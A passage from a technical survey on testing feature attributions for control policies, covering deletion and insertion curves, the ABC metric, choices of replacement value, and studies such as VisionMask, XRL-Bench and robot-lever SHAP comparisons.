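| v, p, q, c | 0, 0.3, 1.1, 1.1, 1.1 | 0.69 |
| q, p, v, c | 0, 0, 0.8, 1.1, 1.1 | 0.56 |
| c, q, v, p | 0, 0, 0, 0.3, 1.1 | 0.19 |

The correct order scores 0.81, the maximum for this state. The score is well below 1 because, with four features, the first step takes up a quarter of the curve's width. The maximum differs from state to state, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing the best and average scores for that state. Here the average over all 24 orders is 0.5.

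The order p, q, v, c scores higher than v, p, q, c, even though it ranks q, an unused sensor, above the velocity v. The area depends mostly on how early the feature with the largest contribution appears in the order, so ranking an irrelevant feature too high can lower the score less than swapping two relevant ones.

Tied scores also affect the result. The Shapley version that infers absent features from present ones gives p and q the same score, −0.4. If the sorting routine puts p first, the result is 0.74, and if it puts q first, 0.56. Many routines break ties by the order of the columns in the data file, which has nothing to do with the explanation. Averaging over the two orders gives 0.65.

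The insertion test starts from an action of zero, 1.1 away from the original. Restoring p reduces the distance to 0.3 and restoring v reduces it to zero, for a normalised area of 0.19. In the insertion test, a small area is good. The insertion and deletion areas add up to 1 here because each feature contributes a fixed amount and both contributions change the action in the same direction. For most policies, the two tests give separate information.

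### VisionMask, a version for reinforcement-learning agents

In reinforcement learning, deletion and insertion tests have mainly been used on agents that play from images. Zuo, Khan and colleagues presented VisionMask in *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (IJCAI 2025). VisionMask is a neural network that draws a heatmap for each action an agent could take. They tested it on Super Mario Bros, the Atari games Enduro, Seaquest and Ms. Pac-Man, the 3D shooter VizDoom and the driving simulator Highway-env, using between 969 and 1,993 recorded states for each.

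Their deletion test starts with a mask of ones and sets its pixels to zero one at a time, in order of importance. At each step the agent receives the recorded pixel wherever the mask is one and the reference pixel wherever it is zero, and the tester records the probability of the action the agent originally chose. The insertion test starts with a mask of zeros. Both tests stop after a fraction α of the pixels. The table compares VisionMask with the best of five other methods in each environment, in percent. Lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores are better.

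| Environment | Deletion, VisionMask | Deletion, best other | Insertion, VisionMask | Insertion, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros | 20.4 | 18.9 | 67.6 | 49.0 |
| Enduro | 32.9 | 33.3 | 41.2 | 39.1 |
| Seaquest | 6.4 | 7.6 | 34.3 | 30.0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 17.0 | 18.8 | 62.8 | 59.2 |
| VizDoom | 14.2 | 14.4 | 18.1 | 17.6 |
| Highway-env | 19.8 | 20.0 | 25.8 | 25.6 |

VisionMask scores best on every test except deletion in Super Mario Bros., but several of the margins are a fraction of a point, and the results come without standard errors. On Highway-env, all six methods have deletion scores between 19.8 and 20.9. The agent there has five actions, so an even split would give each one a probability of 20 percent. The agent outputs an estimated value for each action, and a formula converts those values into probabilities. If the values are close together, the probabilities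 stay close to an even split, which may be why the test hardly separates the methods.

VisionMask also has an advantage because its training objective is close to what the two tests measure. Zuo and colleagues trained it so that the highlighted pixels alone lead the agent to its original action, while the remaining pixels leave the agent with no preference among actions. The high scores show that the training worked, but they are weaker evidence that VisionMask explains the agent better than methods without such training.

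Numerical actions require recording a different quantity, because a continuous policy gives a single action a probability density rather than a probability, and the density works poorly in these tests. Suppose the cart's policy is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1. Deleting v shifts the mean by 0.3, and the density at the original action falls to about 1 percent of its original value. Deleting p shifts the mean by 0.8, and the density falls almost to zero. In both cases the curve drops almost completely at the first step, so the deletion orders p, v and v, p give almost the same area under the curve.

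Recording the distance between mean actions avoids this problem. It also fits the continuous version of SVERL, in which Beechey and colleagues explain the mean of a Gaussian policy with a fixed spread. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) makes a similar substitution for object detectors, which output boxes as well as classes. It replaces the class probability with a score for the similarity between the original detection and the detector's output on the partly hidden image. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for inspecting models of the Earth system, records the absolute change in the predicted value, in standard deviations of that variable.

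Another adjustment is to record a value for the unaltered state. Zuo and colleagues' pseudocode records its first value only after the first replacement. This makes no difference with tens of thousands of pixels, but with four features it leaves out one of only five points.

### Whether a high score is good or bad

A high deletion score is good in some papers and bad in others, usually because the curves record different things.

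| What the curve records | Good deletion score | Good insertion score |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the original class or action | Low | High |
| Drop in that probability | High | Low |
| Probability that the decision flips | High | Low |
| Distance from the original action | High | Low |
| Task success, lost in deletion or recovered in insertion | High | High |

Petsiuk et al. and Zuo et al. follow the first row, and the AOPC follows the second. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) applies what it calls the classical tests to language models but records how often the classification flips, which reverses both directions. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), which reruns robot policies with parts of their input missing, follows the last row.

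Some papers combine the two scores. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2025) defines faithfulness as the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better. That works for probabilities, but if the tester records distances from the original action, the same subtraction gives the best explanation the lowest score. Both scores should appear beside the difference, partly so readers can catch errors. In the paper's image results, for example, the combined scores for the two variants of its method match the separate scores only if the two insertion scores are swapped.

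When the output is a number, the tester must also decide which changes count in the explanation's favour. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) compare eight ways of scoring explanations, assuming that higher outputs mean more support for the decision. They note that for other regression outputs, someone has to specify which changes count. Torque is one of these outputs, since a higher torque doesn't inherently mean more support for the action. Measuring the distance between the original and altered outputs treats every change as support, which causes trouble when features push the output in opposite directions.

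### When features pull in opposite directions

When the cart is at p = 0.4 and moving back at v = −0.6, the position term contributes −0.8 (a push left) and the velocity term +0.3 (a push right), so the action is −0.5. Deleting p changes the action to +0.3, which is 0.8 from the original. Deleting v as well makes the action zero, which is 0.5 from the original. The curve for the deletion order p, v, q, c therefore rises to 0.8, falls to 0.5 and stays there, and its area divided by the final change is 1.03.

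A normalised score above 1 is arithmetically correct, though it looks like a programming error. If the tester deletes v last, in the order p, q, c, v, the change stays at 0.8 until the final step and the normalised area rises to 1.33. This is the best score in this state, so an explanation that ranks the velocity below the duplicate sensor and the motor temperature scores higher than one that correctly places v second.

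Dividing by the final change can also fail. At p = 0.15 and v = −0.6, the two terms cancel and the action is zero, as it is when every feature is deleted. The final change is therefore zero and the normalised area is undefined, although both features matter. Near such states, the final change is very small and the normalised scores are very large, so a few of them can dominate an average. Dividing by a fixed quantity, such as the command's range, avoids both problems.

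In *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) propose a remedy for the ordering problem. They keep the sign of the output and run two tests, both of which replace recorded values with reference values. The upward test starts with the features whose replacement should raise the output most and ends with those whose replacement should lower it most. The downward test uses the opposite order. They call the upward test the insertion test and the downward test the deletion test, although neither restores a feature.

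They then compare each curve with the straight line between its end points. Let f be a single command and $s^{(j)}$ the state after j replacements. With the area written as a plain sum, the area between the curve and the line (ABC) is

$$\mathrm{ABC} = \sum_{j=0}^{n} f(s^{(j)}) - \frac{n+1}{2}\bigl(f(s)+f(r)\bigr)$$

for the upward test. The downward test uses the same expression with the sign reversed, so a large value is good in both. The line matters because a regression output may start and end anywhere, unlike the probability of a class, which usually ends near zero once the image is gone.

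For the cart at v = −0.6, replacing p raises the action by 0.8 and replacing v lowers it by 0.3. The upward order is p, q, c, v, and the action goes from −0.5 to 0.3, stays there for three steps and ends at zero. The actions sum to 0.4 and the line sums to −1.25, so the ABC is 1.65. The downward test also gives 1.65. Now v correctly comes last in the upward test and first in the downward test, because its effect is opposite to that of p.

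Features should be sorted by signed score when the test measures a signed output, and by absolute score when it measures a distance, as in *GNN-VIEW*. Sorting the cart's features by absolute score for the upward test would produce the order p, v, q, c and give 1.05 instead of 1.65, making a perfectly accurate attribution look mediocre. With distances, the tester also has to watch for opposing features. An action with several commands needs a separate pair of signed tests for each command.

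### Interactions between features

If each feature contributes a fixed amount to the output, the theory is simple. Let $\Delta_j$ be the change in f from replacing the feature in position j. Then

$$\mathrm{ABC} = \sum_{j=1}^{n}\Bigl(\frac{n+1}{2}-j\Bigr)\Delta_j ,$$

and sorting by $\Delta_j$ gives the largest possible value. The Shapley values rank the features in the same way when they use the same reference. Under a random order the ABC averages zero, so a positive average means that the attribution beats chance.

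A network's features usually interact, so that replacing two of them together changes the output by more or less than the sum of the separate changes. For a pair, the interaction $\Delta_{\{j,k\}}$ is that difference. Larger sets have interactions of their own, defined as whatever the smaller sets leave unexplained. Hama and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \sum_{u}\bigl(n-\lceil u\rceil+1\bigr)\Delta_u ,$$

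where the sum runs over all sets u of features, including the empty set, for which $\Delta_\varnothing = f(s)$, and ⌈u⌉ is the position of the last member of u to be replaced (zero for the empty set). An interaction does not affect the curve until its last member has changed. A high upward score therefore requires all the members of a positive interaction to come early, and at least one member of a negative interaction to come late.

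This also changes what chance looks like. Under a random order the expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ABC}) = \frac{n+1}{2}\sum_{u\neq\varnothing}\frac{1-|u|}{1+|u|}\,\Delta_u ,$$

where |u| is the number of features in u. Single features drop out of the sum. A pair contributes $-(n+1)/6$ times its interaction, because the later of two randomly placed features comes past the middle of the order on average. A positive ABC is thus no longer proof of a better-than-random ranking. The two tests err in opposite directions, however, and Hama and colleagues show that the sum of the upward and downward ABC still averages zero under random orders, whatever the interactions.

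Their counterexample shows that the Shapley order does not always give the highest insertion AUC. Three features have separate effects of 3, 2 and 1, and the first two have an interaction of A = −1.5, as they might if their information overlapped. The Shapley value splits an interaction equally between its members, so the values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1, which gives the order 1, 2, 3. Inserting the features in this order raises the output from 0 to 3, then to 3 + 2 − 1.5 = 3.5, then to 4.5, for an AUC of 11. With the order 1, 3, 2, the output rises to 3, 4 and 4.5, and the AUC is 11.5 because the negative interaction enters only at the last step. The Shapley order also falls short for any other A between −2 and −1, but never with only two features.

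In this example the line accounts for 9, so the Shapley order has an ABC of 2, the other order 2.5, and a random order already averages 1. The downward test reverses the verdict. There the Shapley ranking, taken from the bottom up, earns 0.5, and its rival earns −0.5. The sums are 2.5 for the Shapley order and 2.0 for the rival. This is no accident. One test places a pair's interaction at the position of its later member and the other at that of its earlier member, so adding the tests splits it equally, as the Shapley value does. If no more than two features interact at a time, the formulas of Hama and colleagues give

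$$\mathrm{ABC}+\mathrm{ABC}' = \sum_{j=1}^{n}(n+1-2j)\,\phi_j ,$$

where ABC′ is the downward score and $\phi_j$ is the Shapley value of the feature in position j of the upward order. The Shapley order always maximises this sum. Adding the two tests is therefore a good way to remove the bias from pairwise interactions, but it is not a neutral way to compare Shapley methods with others.

The Shapley order also gets the best score on each test separately whenever the output is a strictly increasing function of a sum of separate contributions. Hama and colleagues had logistic regression in mind, but the result also applies to a policy that applies tanh to a weighted sum of its inputs. If the function is differentiable, integrated gradients give the same order. This is generally not guaranteed for a policy network with several layers, so part of the difference between two scores may come from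 where interactions between inputs fall in the order.

### Six attribution methods compared

Hama and colleagues ran both tests on two networks trained on tables of numbers. One predicts house prices in Bangalore from 38 features, most of them yes-or-no. The other predicts a mass from 16 measurements of a pair of electrons at CERN. Only eight of these measurements are independent, and physics determines the other eight from them; a robot's state has similar dependencies. The reference for each case was a similar record with a very different prediction. The table gives the mean ABC over 391 houses, in tens of millions of rupees, and over 2,000 collisions, in gigaelectronvolts.

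| Method | Houses, upward | Houses, downward | Electrons, upward | Electrons, downward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 0.628 | 0.423 | 18.5 | 16.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.572 | 0.422 | 18.3 | 16.3 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.548 | 0.425 | 18.1 | 16.6 |
| LIME | 0.499 | 0.395 | 17.3 | 15.8 |
| Gradient times input | 0.206 | 0.185 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| Plain gradient | −0.093 | −0.098 | −1.3 | 0.2 |
| Random order | −0.020 | −0.023 | −0.4 | −0.3 |

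Kernel SHAP is Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose approximation to the Shapley value. DeepLIFT passes differences from the reference back through the network, and LIME fits a linear model to the outputs for altered inputs. These three methods and integrated gradients all use the reference, and they score much better than the two methods that don't.

Plain gradients did no better than chance, but an attribution can fail a deletion test and still be right about what it was meant to describe. The gradient measures how the action responds to small changes in a variable, while the test replaces the variable's value. For example, when the cart is close to its mark but moving fast, at p = 0.05 and v = 0.6, the gradient ranks p first, although v contributes three times as much to the action. Deleting variables in the gradient's order gives a normalised deletion area of 0.69, against 0.81 for the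 order v, p, q, c.

In the upward test on the houses, Kernel SHAP leads integrated gradients by an average of 0.057. That is less than twice the standard error of either method's mean, which is about 0.03, so the separate means don't establish that the gap is real. But both methods ranked the features of the same houses, so the tester can take the difference house by house. The average of these differences has a standard error of only 0.007, which is clear evidence of a gap. In the downward test the average difference is 0.001 with a standard error of 0.003, so there is almost no gap. Comparisons between methods on a controller should likewise use the same states and paired differences.

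Kernel SHAP also required much more computation. An exact calculation on the electron data took 65,536 evaluations of the network, whereas integrated gradients on the house data used 500 points along the line from baseline to input. Exact Kernel SHAP needs far fewer evaluations for controllers with fewer inputs, so computation is a weaker reason to prefer integrated gradients there.

An output may be able to move further in one direction than the other. The predicted mass cannot fall below zero but can rise a long way. When Hama and colleagues used randomly chosen records as the reference, Kernel SHAP's upward score was 30.4 and its downward score 11.8. Motor commands have hard limits at both ends. A command already at its upper limit can only go down, so a low upward score in that state reflects the limit rather than the attribution.

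### Single features or groups

Some inputs should be replaced together. Many policies receive an angle as a sine and a cosine, and replacing only one of them produces a pair of values that no angle has. Others receive the last few readings of each sensor, and replacing only the latest leaves the policy with nearly the same information. *GNN-VIEW* runs its deletion test on single entries and again on whole fields, where a field is one variable at one time step over the entire globe. It never deletes some inputs, such as fixed map features. For a controller, the equivalent might be a constant that describes the robot's mass.

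Grouping features changes the scale of the score. If the cart's two position sensors form one group, the best order is position, velocity, temperature, and the curve's values are 0, 0.8, 1.1 and 1.1. Its normalised area is 0.74. The best single-feature order scored 0.81, although both explanations are equally accurate. Scores are comparable only between rankings of the same groups.

Grouping also prevents the test from showing whether the attribution found the right sensor. That may not matter for a claim about how the cart uses its position, but a claim about a cable depends on identifying the right sensor, so the groups should be no coarser than the claim. The tester also has to state how each group is scored. Adding signed scores lets a +2 and a −2 cancel, which suits a signed test if the group's effects also cancel in the output. Adding absolute scores favours large groups.

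### Full or partial curves

Stopping early, as Samek and colleagues did, focuses the test on the features the attribution ranks highest and keeps the altered states closer to real ones. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) gives a related reason for preferring deletion to insertion, which is that a deletion curve starts from the real input and an insertion curve starts from an artificial one. It also finds that deletion gives better scores to attributions that concentrate on a few regions, while insertion gives better scores to those that spread importance more widely.

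With a small state vector, a full curve takes few evaluations, so their number is no reason to stop early. Full curves end at the same point for every ranking, so only the order of the features can affect the area. In a partial test, the end points differ too. After one deletion, for example, the cart's action has changed by 0.8 if p was deleted first and by 0.3 if v was, so the score of a test that stops there depends entirely on the top feature. The ABC needs the full curve because its line ends at the state with every feature replaced. It is sensible to compute full curves, report the areas, and plot the average curve so that readers can see whether two methods differ in the first few steps or only among features that hardly matter. If the test does stop early, the stopping point has to be reported with the score.

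### Which states to test

A controller spends much of its time doing very little. If a cart reaches its target three seconds into a ten-second run recorded at fifty steps a second, 350 of the 500 states show it nearly still, with an action close to zero. A plain average of raw changes will therefore be small for every attribution. Normalising each state by its own final change is no better, because the 350 idle states together then get more than twice the weight of the 150 in which the cart was moving. Sampling and reporting each phase of the task separately is safer. States just before failures are worth sampling separately too, because failures are often why people want an explanation.

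Neighbouring states are also nearly copies of each other. Five hundred states from one run carry less information than five hundred independent ones, so a standard error that treats them as independent will be far too small. Averaging within each episode first, and then computing the standard error across episodes, avoids this. Near-copies also cause a problem for explainers that learn from recorded states, as VisionMask does. If frames from the same moment of play appear in both the training and test data, the test states are not new to the explainer.

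An attribution may also give a single ranking for the whole policy. Such a ranking will score poorly in some states even if it is right on average, because no single order is best everywhere. The cart's action depends mostly on p when the cart is far from the mark, and on v when it is close and moving fast. A fair test compares the ranking with other single rankings on the same states.

### What a ranking leaves out

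Deletion and insertion tests use only the order of the scores. At p = 0.4 and v = 0.6, a second attribution could give p a score of −1.09 and v a score of −0.01. The scores would still add up to the action of −1.1, and the order would still be p, v, q, c, so the area would still be 0.81. But an engineer reading them would conclude that the cart was hardly braking, even though the velocity term supplied more than a quarter of the command.

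Shanklin and colleagues point out that people can read an attribution as a set of important features, as a ranking, or as a prediction of how much the output will change. If the attribution will be used as a prediction, the test has to use the values of the scores. Faithfulness correlation does this by comparing the summed scores of the replaced features with the observed change over many replacements. *GNN-VIEW* applies it to the 166 fields one at a time. For the cart with single replacements, the accurate scores have a correlation of 1 with the changes. The misleading scores still reach 0.93, mainly because both attributions give p by far the largest score.

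Infidelity is a stricter measure, defined as the average squared difference between the change the attribution predicts and the change that occurs, so lower is better. Over the same four replacements, it is zero for the accurate scores and 0.042 for the misleading ones, or a typical error of about 0.2 in an action of 1.1. Infidelity can also be high for an attribution that ranks every feature correctly if its scores are in different units, as gradients often are. Gradients must first be multiplied by the amount each feature changed.

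## Choosing what replaces a removed feature

The deletion and insertion tests on the cart replaced each removed feature with zero, which did little harm because the cart's policy is a weighted sum. With a trained network, the choice of replacement value can determine the result. The replacement values commonly used for images also behave differently on physical measurements.

### Zero and the average

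Zero is just a black pixel in an image, but it is often an especially meaningful sensor reading. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft has to touch down on a pad. *ReShap* (2026) lists its eight readings as the horizontal and vertical position, the two velocities, the angle, the angular velocity and a yes-or-no contact signal for each leg. An angle of zero means the craft is upright, and velocities of zero mean it is at rest. An insertion test that uses zero as the replacement value therefore starts from a craft standing still on the pad with neither leg touching it.

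Replacing a feature with zero can also hide its importance. If the craft is already upright, its angle is already zero, so the replacement changes nothing, however strongly the policy reacts to a tilt. For other measurements, zero makes no sense as a replacement. Hama and colleagues repeat a warning from medicine that zero is a bad reference value for blood sugar.

The training average is a better replacement than zero for a quantity such as tank pressure, which stays within a narrow band far from zero. For other readings, the average can be an impossible value. A leg-contact signal is always 0 or 1, but its average might be 0.2. If a joint turns evenly through full circles and the policy receives its angle as a sine and a cosine, both average zero, but no angle has a sine and cosine that are both zero. If a craft tilts left as often as right, its average angle is zero, so using the average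 has the same problem as using zero.

Many training programs normalise each input feature by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Inserting a zero after this step sets the feature to its average, whereas inserting it before the step sets the raw reading to zero. If a tank's pressure averages 7 bar with a standard deviation of 0.2 bar, a raw reading of zero reaches the network as −35, far outside the range seen in training. Two testers who both report "zero" may therefore have run very different tests. *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* (Heyrman, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists this normalisation as switched off for its legged robots, which were trained to imitate people and dogs, so a zero inserted there is a raw reading of zero.

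### Noise and values borrowed from other states

Adding small Gaussian noise to a reading keeps it close to its true value, so the test measures sensitivity, much as a gradient does. Like a gradient, the measured change is almost zero when a command is at its limit. On the cart, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 changes the action by 0.016 on average when added to p and by 0.004 when added to v. This four-to-one ratio matches that of the gradients and is the same in every state, even where v supplies most of the action.

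Even small noise can produce inputs unlike those the policy was trained on. Heyrman and colleagues trained their quadruped with random errors of up to 0.1 in the joint positions and 1.5 in the joint velocities, so a tester can add noise within those ranges without leaving the training distribution. A policy trained on exact readings has never received readings from two sensors that are even slightly inconsistent, and it may amplify the inconsistency.

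*XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) scored seven attribution methods on the same agents, once by replacing features with zeros and once by adding small Gaussian noise. On Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the paper's own method, TabularSHAP, ranked first with zeros and sixth with noise, while TabularLIME ranked last with zeros and fourth with noise. On Lunar Lander, switching from zeros to noise moved TabularSHAP from first to fifth and TabularLIME from fifth to first.

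The replacement may not explain the whole reversal, because the zero score measures whether the agent still picks the same action from a short list, while the noise score measures how far the network's output moves. Xiong and colleagues attribute TabularSHAP's average results with noise to the uncertainty of perturbations. But zero is not a neutral baseline for judging the noise results, since four zeros in Cart Pole represent a motionless upright pole in the middle of the track, which is the state the agent is trying to achieve.

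Another option is to replace the feature's value with its value in a randomly chosen recorded state. Each replacement is then a value the sensor has produced, so a binary signal stays binary. Linked inputs, such as the sine and cosine of an angle, should come from the same recorded state.

The result depends on the draw, so the tester needs many draws and has to decide whether to average before or after measuring the change in action. Suppose the cart's recorded positions are spread evenly between −1 and 1. At p = 0.4, averaging the actions first and then comparing the average with the original action gives a change of 0.8, while measuring the change for each draw and then averaging gives 1.16. At p = 0, the two procedures give 0 and 1. Measuring first is therefore safer for testing a claim that the policy depends on a feature, because the effect doesn't vanish when the feature is at its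 average.

### Three policies that act alike

A borrowed value can still contradict the readings that remain, as can zero or the average. The cart's two position sensors show how much this matters. Compare the original policy with two others:

$$a = -(2p + 0.5v)$$

$$a = -(p + q + 0.5v)$$

$$a = -\bigl(2p + 0.5v + 10(p - q)\bigr)$$

As long as p = q, all three give the same action, so they drive the cart along the same path and earn the same return. The table shows how much each action changes at p = q = 0.4 and v = 0.6.

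| Replacement | Only p | Both sensors equally | With the term 10(p − q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| p set to zero | 0.8 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| q set to zero | 0 | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| p and q both set to zero | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| p predicted from q | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The change of 4.8 in the third policy is more than four times the size of the original action. It comes mostly from the sensors contradicting each other, which never happened in training. The contradiction also distorts the deletion curve. Deleting the features in order of the size of their separate effects (p, q, v, c) gives a normalised area of 1.65. The order p, v, c, q gives 3.53, because the sensors contradict each other for longer. An explanation therefore scores better on the test if it ranks q below the motor temperature, even though q has a weight of 10 in the formula.

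Predicting the missing value from the remaining features avoids the contradiction. The tester fits a model to recorded states and uses it to fill each gap. With q = 0.4 still present, the model predicts p = 0.4, and the action stays the same under all three policies. This hides a real dependence, because the first policy gets the cart's position only from p and would lose it if that cable broke.

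The problem grows with the number of related sensors. On a walking robot, the other readings may predict almost any single reading well, so the first few deletions have little effect in any order. The prediction model can also be wrong. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) lists the need to model these relationships as a disadvantage of the approach. Even an accurate average can be an impossible value. If a leg is always either forward or back for certain values of the other readings, the average prediction puts it in the middle. Sampling one of the likely values avoids this.

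### True to the model or true to the data

The choice between independent and predicted values depends on what an explanation is for, which is disputed. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) named the two positions in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. An explanation that is true to the model credits the inputs the function uses, while one that is true to the data credits every input that carries relevant information.

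Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for explanations that are faithful to the model, using the example of a function that takes two inputs, which are always equal, and returns the first. Like the cart's second sensor, the unused input receives credit if removed inputs are replaced with values predicted from the remaining ones, but receives none if the replacements vary independently of them.

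Their argument separates a property of the world from the number that enters the program. A cart has only one true position, but the two inputs that report it can differ, and only the inputs cause the output. Setting one input by hand and leaving the others unchanged therefore shows that input's effect, whatever relationships hold outside the computer. The argument is stronger in control because sensors fail. If the first sensor went dead, the cart would receive zero from p and 0.4 from q, and the three policies would then behave very differently.

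*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) argues for replacement values that keep the input on the data manifold, the set of inputs that obey the relationships in the data, such as p = q. Adding any multiple of p − q to a policy doesn't change what it does on that set. The position terms of the cart's three policies are 2m + d, 2m and 2m + 11d, where m = (p + q)/2 is the mean reading and d = p − q is the difference. Since d was always zero in training, the cart's experience could not determine the weight on d, so an explanation that distinguishes the three policies describes something that training left to chance.

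Frye and colleagues also show that contradictory inputs can produce plainly wrong explanations. They simulated points with 20 readings of one hidden switch. In normal points all the readings agreed, apart from noise, and in outliers the first five showed the opposite setting. A detector told the two kinds apart perfectly, so a correct explanation of an outlier should give those five readings the largest scores. When absent readings were replaced with values drawn independently from other points, the explanation was wrong for a quarter of outliers at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest, because mixing readings from different points itself created outliers. Errors were far rarer when the replacements preserved the relationships between readings. A controller trained to stop when its sensors disagree would have the same problem, because removing any redundant sensor could trigger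 the stop.

A policy's behaviour on unrealistic inputs may even be a misleading guide to its behaviour on realistic ones. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes earlier work on classifiers that relied entirely on a sensitive feature, such as racial background, for realistic inputs. When researchers changed the classifiers' behaviour only on unrealistic inputs, the Shapley values for that feature disappeared. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives an example without deliberate manipulation, in which a classifier happens to label any picture full of random black pixels a dog. An explanation of its output for a picture of a real dog then partly describes its response to black pixels.

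Choosing replacements that fit the data also has a drawback. Frye and colleagues prove that for a perfectly accurate classifier, the values their method assigns depend only on how informative each feature is about the label, so every perfect classifier receives the same explanation. That is useful to someone studying the data but not to someone checking a particular controller. The behaviour version of SVERL, by Beechey and colleagues, shares this property and would credit the cart's two position sensors equally.

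Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice should depend on the explanation's purpose. For a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what would change the bank's decision, the explanation should be true to the model. For biologists looking for genes that influence the response to a drug, it should be true to the data. In a simulation with 40 relevant genes among 1,000, more of the relevant genes were identified when the explanations shared credit among correlated genes. Sarpong and Commey likewise recommend independent replacement for debugging and prediction for measuring how informative a feature is. *Null importance* (2026) makes finer distinctions, separating features that only correlate with an outcome from those that improve a prediction, change the fitted function or have a causal effect.

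To test a claim that the policy depends on a single sensor, the tester has to break the link between that sensor and the rest, accept contradictory inputs, and check how much they distort the result. To test a claim about position in general, the tester can replace p and q together. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* proposes a middle way, setting features by hand but considering only realistic combinations. That helps when two sensors are loosely related, but if they always agree, no realistic input separates them.

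### The robot arm and the lever

The choice of replacement also affected explanations of a real robot. In *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation*, Remman, Strümke and Lekkas (2021) trained a policy in simulation to move a lever to a target angle with a small robot arm, then ran it on the real arm. The policy received eight features: three joint angles, the gripper opening, the horizontal and vertical distances from the hand to the lever, and the lever's current and target angles. It output movements for the shoulder, elbow and wrist, and a command to open or close the gripper.

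Remman and colleagues compared ordinary SHAP, which treats features as independent, with causal SHAP, which Heskes, Sijben and colleagues described in *Causal Shapley Values* (2020). Causal SHAP requires the user to state which features influence which others. Fixing a feature then shifts the expected values of the features it influences, and it receives credit for those indirect effects too. They placed the target angle first in the causal order, then the joint angles, then the gripper opening and the two distances, and finally the lever angle.

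Remman and colleagues explained one moment each of pushing, grasping and pulling the lever. Ordinary SHAP generally gave more credit to the two distances between hand and lever. During the pull, these distances received more than half of the total credit for three of the four commands. Causal SHAP shifted credit to the joint angles, because moving a joint moves the hand and so changes the distances. Causal SHAP also gave the lever angle the lowest overall score at the moment of grasping. Remman and colleagues found this curious, since the lever's position should matter a great deal for grasping it.

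They prefer the causal explanations largely because these agree better with human intuition. They did not run a faithfulness test. Ordinary and causal SHAP would need different tests, and failing the test meant for the other would not count against either method. Overwriting a joint reading while leaving the distances unchanged tests the direct effect, which ordinary SHAP describes. Moving the joint in a simulator and recomputing the distances tests the total effect, which causal SHAP describes.

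Causal SHAP's results also depend on the stated order of the features. Remman and colleagues had to place the target angle in that order although it influences no other feature, and the software treated the joint angles as affecting the gripper opening, which is not necessarily true. Causal SHAP doesn't always spread credit across correlated features. Heskes and colleagues show that when two features share a common cause and don't influence each other, their causal SHAP values equal their ordinary ones. This applies to the cart's two sensors, because the true position determines both readings and tampering with one doesn't change the other. Given this causal structure, causal SHAP would assign no credit to the unused sensor.

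### Shuffling between running robots

Heyrman and colleagues borrowed values on a much larger scale. Their policies contain two encoders, small networks that each summarise the recent movement the robot should imitate. One detects repeating rhythms using wavelets, short waves that pick out patterns at different time scales. The other, a variational encoder, captures irregular detail. The rest of the policy receives both summaries, the latest frame of the target movement, the robot's own readings and its previous action.

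To find out which encoder mattered, they ran 1,000 simulated robots at once, each imitating a different movement. At every control step they shuffled one encoder's output among the robots, so each robot received a real summary of another robot's target movement. The table gives the average error in joint position, in radians.

| Encoder shuffled | Humanoid | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2035 | 0.1047 |
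| Variational | 0.2225 | 0.1087 |
| Wavelet | 0.2036 | 0.1466 |
| Both | 0.2224 | 0.1526 |

Removing the wavelet summary had little effect on the humanoid but a large effect on the quadruped. Because there were only two encoders, Heyrman and colleagues could calculate exact Shapley values from the four results. Keeping the wavelet information intact reduced the quadruped's error by 0.0429, while keeping the variational information intact reduced it by 0.0050. These figures come from one trained policy per robot.

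Shuffling is clearly better than zeros because it moves each summary as a whole, which preserves the relationships among its numbers. But the shuffled summary no longer matches the policy's other inputs. A robot may receive the rhythm of a trot, the latest frame of a slow turn, and body readings from a third situation. If each step used a fresh shuffle, the summary also jumped between unrelated movements 50 times a second. Some of the quadruped's extra error may therefore come from conflicting inputs rather than missing information. Taking summaries only from robots in similar postures, and keeping the same source robot for a while, would reduce the conflict.

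The humanoid result is easier to interpret. If even a contradictory wavelet summary has almost no effect, the policy can hardly be relying on it. Provided that no other input can supply the missing information, a small change after a harsh replacement is stronger evidence that the policy doesn't rely on a feature than a large change is that it does.

The quadruped also survived 90 percent of its episodes with both encoders intact and 99 percent with both shuffled. Heyrman and colleagues measured the error only while a robot survived, so the four error figures cover slightly different stretches of movement.

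### Changing the world instead of the reading

In a simulator, the tester can keep all the sensors consistent by changing the state of the machine and recomputing every reading. For example, moving the cart to the mark sets both p and q to zero.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, used this approach to test what people conclude from the heatmaps, or saliency maps, of game-playing agents. They collected 46 claims about agents' behaviour from 11 papers and found additional experimental evidence for only three. They then tested claims of their own in versions of Atari games whose state they could edit.

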